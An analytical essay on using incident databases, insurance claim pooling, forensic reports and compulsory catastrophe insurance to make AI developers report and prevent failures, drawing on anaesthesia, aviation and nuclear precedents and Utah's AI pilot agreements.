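Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to run a similar database for AI, open to companies and individual employees. Copying the immunity would be harder, because most people who work with AI have no licence that a regulator could promise not to act against. Doctors and pharmacists do have licences, so a state could promise not to discipline a doctor who reports that a chatbot on her phone misled her about a dose, provided the patient came to no harm. An engineer at an AI developer is more likely to fear losing her job, so she would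 need protection from retaliation by her employer.

Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary system would persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations, and conclude that some disclosure has to be compulsory.

### What anaesthetists learned from closed claims

In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors reviewed insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. About a third of the 1,541 claims collected by 1990 involved breathing problems, and 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. In 94 claims, a doctor had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. Where doctors had recorded listening to the patient's chest to check the tube, the check had misled them about half the time. An incident count would not have revealed that this standard safeguard often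 failed. A similar review of claims involving AI might find, for example, that supervisors keep approving bad decisions because they read an agent's summaries instead of the original documents.

The society adopted basic monitoring standards in 1986. Around 1990, it added blood oxygen monitoring and a test for carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the right place. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices, according to Trout and colleagues.

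They also report that deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many people regard the project and similar work by mutual insurers as a major cause. Nobody has shown how much of this fall the project caused. The comparison starts before the project did, the first standards came before most of its findings, and drugs, equipment and training also improved.

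In the project's data, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s, but that share can fall simply because more people claim for minor injuries. In a 2006 analysis, the project's researchers found that the share had declined steadily since 1975, apparently unrelated to the spread of the new monitors. They also found that breathing problems caused a smaller proportion of the worst injuries once the monitors were in use, as one would expect if the monitors helped. The project probably showed doctors where to look, and may have sped up some changes.

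The main drawbacks of pooling AI claims are that it takes expert time and that each insurer gives up an advantage by sharing its files. American competition law does not prevent insurers from pooling claims data, but Trout and colleagues note that major cyber insurers formed a partnership to do so only in 2021. Delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for anaesthesia, because a claim can take years to close and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Pooled claims would therefore be most useful for finding faults that persist from one model to the next, such as inventing missing facts, and weaknesses in how people supervise AI.

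### Conditions on payment and purchase

Insurers could get better evidence by refusing to settle a major claim without a forensic report. In the report Trout and colleagues describe, investigators would reconstruct what the agent received and did, and trace the error to its training, its setup or the circumstances. They would also examine management decisions, such as whether someone ignored a bad test result. Writing only that "the chatbot hallucinated" is of little use, because corrupt training data and badly written instructions need different repairs.

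Aviation provides the best precedent, since its investigators routinely look beyond the broken part to maintenance schedules and training. No comparable record shows that reports to insurers would reduce AI failures. The reports would also be expensive. A $50,000 investigation makes sense for a $5 million injury but not for the housing-benefit contractor's $45,000 in settlements. An insurer could deal with this by also requiring a report whenever several small claims involve the same system.

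This condition could easily go wrong. Lawyers might tone the report down, as they do after cyberattacks, or the company might pay the victim itself to avoid an investigation. An injured patient might also wait months for her money, so the insurer should pay her promptly and withhold only what it owes the policyholder until the report arrives.

Buyers can add a similar condition to their contracts, requiring a vendor to tell every customer when any one of them finds a serious fault. One hospital's trial of 3,000 orders would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000. If ten hospitals each ran such a trial on different orders and shared the results, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would find the fault.

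There is little public evidence on how well such clauses work. Vendors might charge more for them or define "serious fault" so narrowly that they never have to send a warning. A better clause would list the events that count as serious faults, such as any tenfold dosing error, and let customers warn one another directly. Hospitals would have a better chance of getting such terms if they bought together.

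### An insurance mandate for a few developers

None of these rules would do much about a catastrophe that starts inside a developer. For that, Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the few companies that build the most advanced models. It would cover only named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological weapons. Each company would need at least $2 billion of cover and could not buy it from a captive, an insurer that the company owns and that covers only that company.

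Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, and threaten to make ordinary insurers set up a joint pool if the developers did not.

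A mutual insurer would have reason to look for faults before they led to claims. It could borrow engineers from its members, inspect their systems and make cover conditional on repairs. Members would also have reason to watch one another, since they would share any losses.

#### The nuclear precedent

Utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act required operators to carry insurance, and insurers formed a joint pool to provide it. The pool's nuclear engineers inspect the plants, and the ratings they use to set premiums correlate with the federal regulator's reports, which suggests that the pool can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

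After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute, backed by a mutual insurer, to inspect one another's plants and share incident data. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then declined sharply, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is unclear how much insurance contributed. The institute usually keeps its safety ratings private. An AI mutual insurer that copied this arrangement might warn rival developers about a near miss without telling the public, so a mandate would need a separate duty to publish.

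The nuclear precedent also has a financial limit. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping liability does not cap the damage. Cover of $2 billion would pay for 0.02% of a $10 trillion AI disaster, so even a careful mutual would have too little at stake in the most extreme disasters.

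#### Whether anyone can price the risk

Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism of cyber insurance applies even more strongly to insurance against AI catastrophes, because insurers have no past ones to study. Trout replies that a government agency would find the risk just as hard to assess, and that an insurer can require specific safeguards even if it can't price the risk exactly.

He also compares how insurers handled four kinds of catastrophe. They did reasonably well with risks they had recognised, even with little data, but badly with risks they had not considered. Life insurers, for example, had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19. But before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

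This is a good argument for making somebody keep an up-to-date list of possible AI disasters, but a weaker one for expecting the premium to be right. Engineers knew how a reactor could melt down, whereas experts still disagree about how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. The mandate is therefore easier to defend as a way to pay for inspections than as a way to set the correct premium.

#### Whether insurance would displace regulation

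If a mutual insurer seemed to have the risk under control, governments might never hire people who could check whether it did. Trout takes this concern seriously but notes that private and public rules can also support each other. Car insurers, for instance, lobbied the government to require airbags.

Trout's own analysis raises a more serious problem. Negligence often depends on industry practice, so a single insurer that covered every leading developer could reduce its payments by keeping the industry's standards low. It would also have less reason to fund research that might raise them. Trout proposes strict liability, under which following good industry practice is no defence. Without that change, an insurance mandate in the United States could entrench weak standards.

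### Separating the duty to report from the duty to pay

Suppose the dosing tool's vendor expects to pay $3 million for injuries. Better unit checks would cost $1 million and cut those payments to $1 million. The vendor also has a file of near misses. Publishing it would help patients' lawyers and add $500,000 to what the vendor expects to pay.

| Rule | Does the vendor buy the checks? | Does it publish the near misses? |
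|---|---|---|
| Full liability and no duty to report | Yes, because they save $2 million | No, because publishing costs $500,000 |
| Immunity for every failure it reports | No, because reported injuries cost it nothing | Yes |
| Full liability, with a duty to report and limits on using reports in court | Yes | Yes, if the penalty for silence is large enough |

Protection from liability brings more reports but weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Strict liability strengthens that incentive, but it gives a company more reason to hide that its system caused an injury. It also gives the company less reason to hide a report that documents carelessness, because the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness.

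The rule in the last row separates the two duties. The vendor must report what happened, and a court cannot treat the report as an admission of fault. Patients can still sue and demand the logs, test results and other underlying evidence. The separation is incomplete, because a patient's lawyer can use a published report to work out which logs to ask for. But injured people need some way to find out what happened to them.

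Hiding a failure also has to cost the vendor more than reporting it. If the state discovers one hidden file in five, New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, costs the vendor an average of $200,000 per hidden file. That is too little if publishing a file costs $500,000. The state could raise the fine above $2.5 million. Alternatively, if limits on using reports in court cut the cost of publishing to $100,000, the existing fine would be enough.

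Utah's pilots already partly separate the duties. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, relaxes the state's licensing rules but leaves patients free to sue over physical harm and bars Nolla from limiting its liability for such harm in its terms of service. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) adds detailed reporting duties. Doctronic must send monthly figures on how often doctors agree with its system, pass on complaints and any harm it learns of, and list lawsuits in a final report. If it breaches its obligations and cannot fix the breach, it loses the state's protection.

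Like the FAA, Utah gives up its own power to punish but does not limit victims' claims. But a company that reports bad results may lose permission to continue, so it has reason to overlook them. Independent checks of randomly chosen prescriptions would make bad results harder to overlook.

The conflict is sharpest for punitive damages. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends them alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance. Weil's formula charges a developer most for small incidents that reveal a catastrophic danger, which are the ones other people most need to hear about. If a court could base the award on the developer's own report, one honest disclosure could cost the developer $1 billion.
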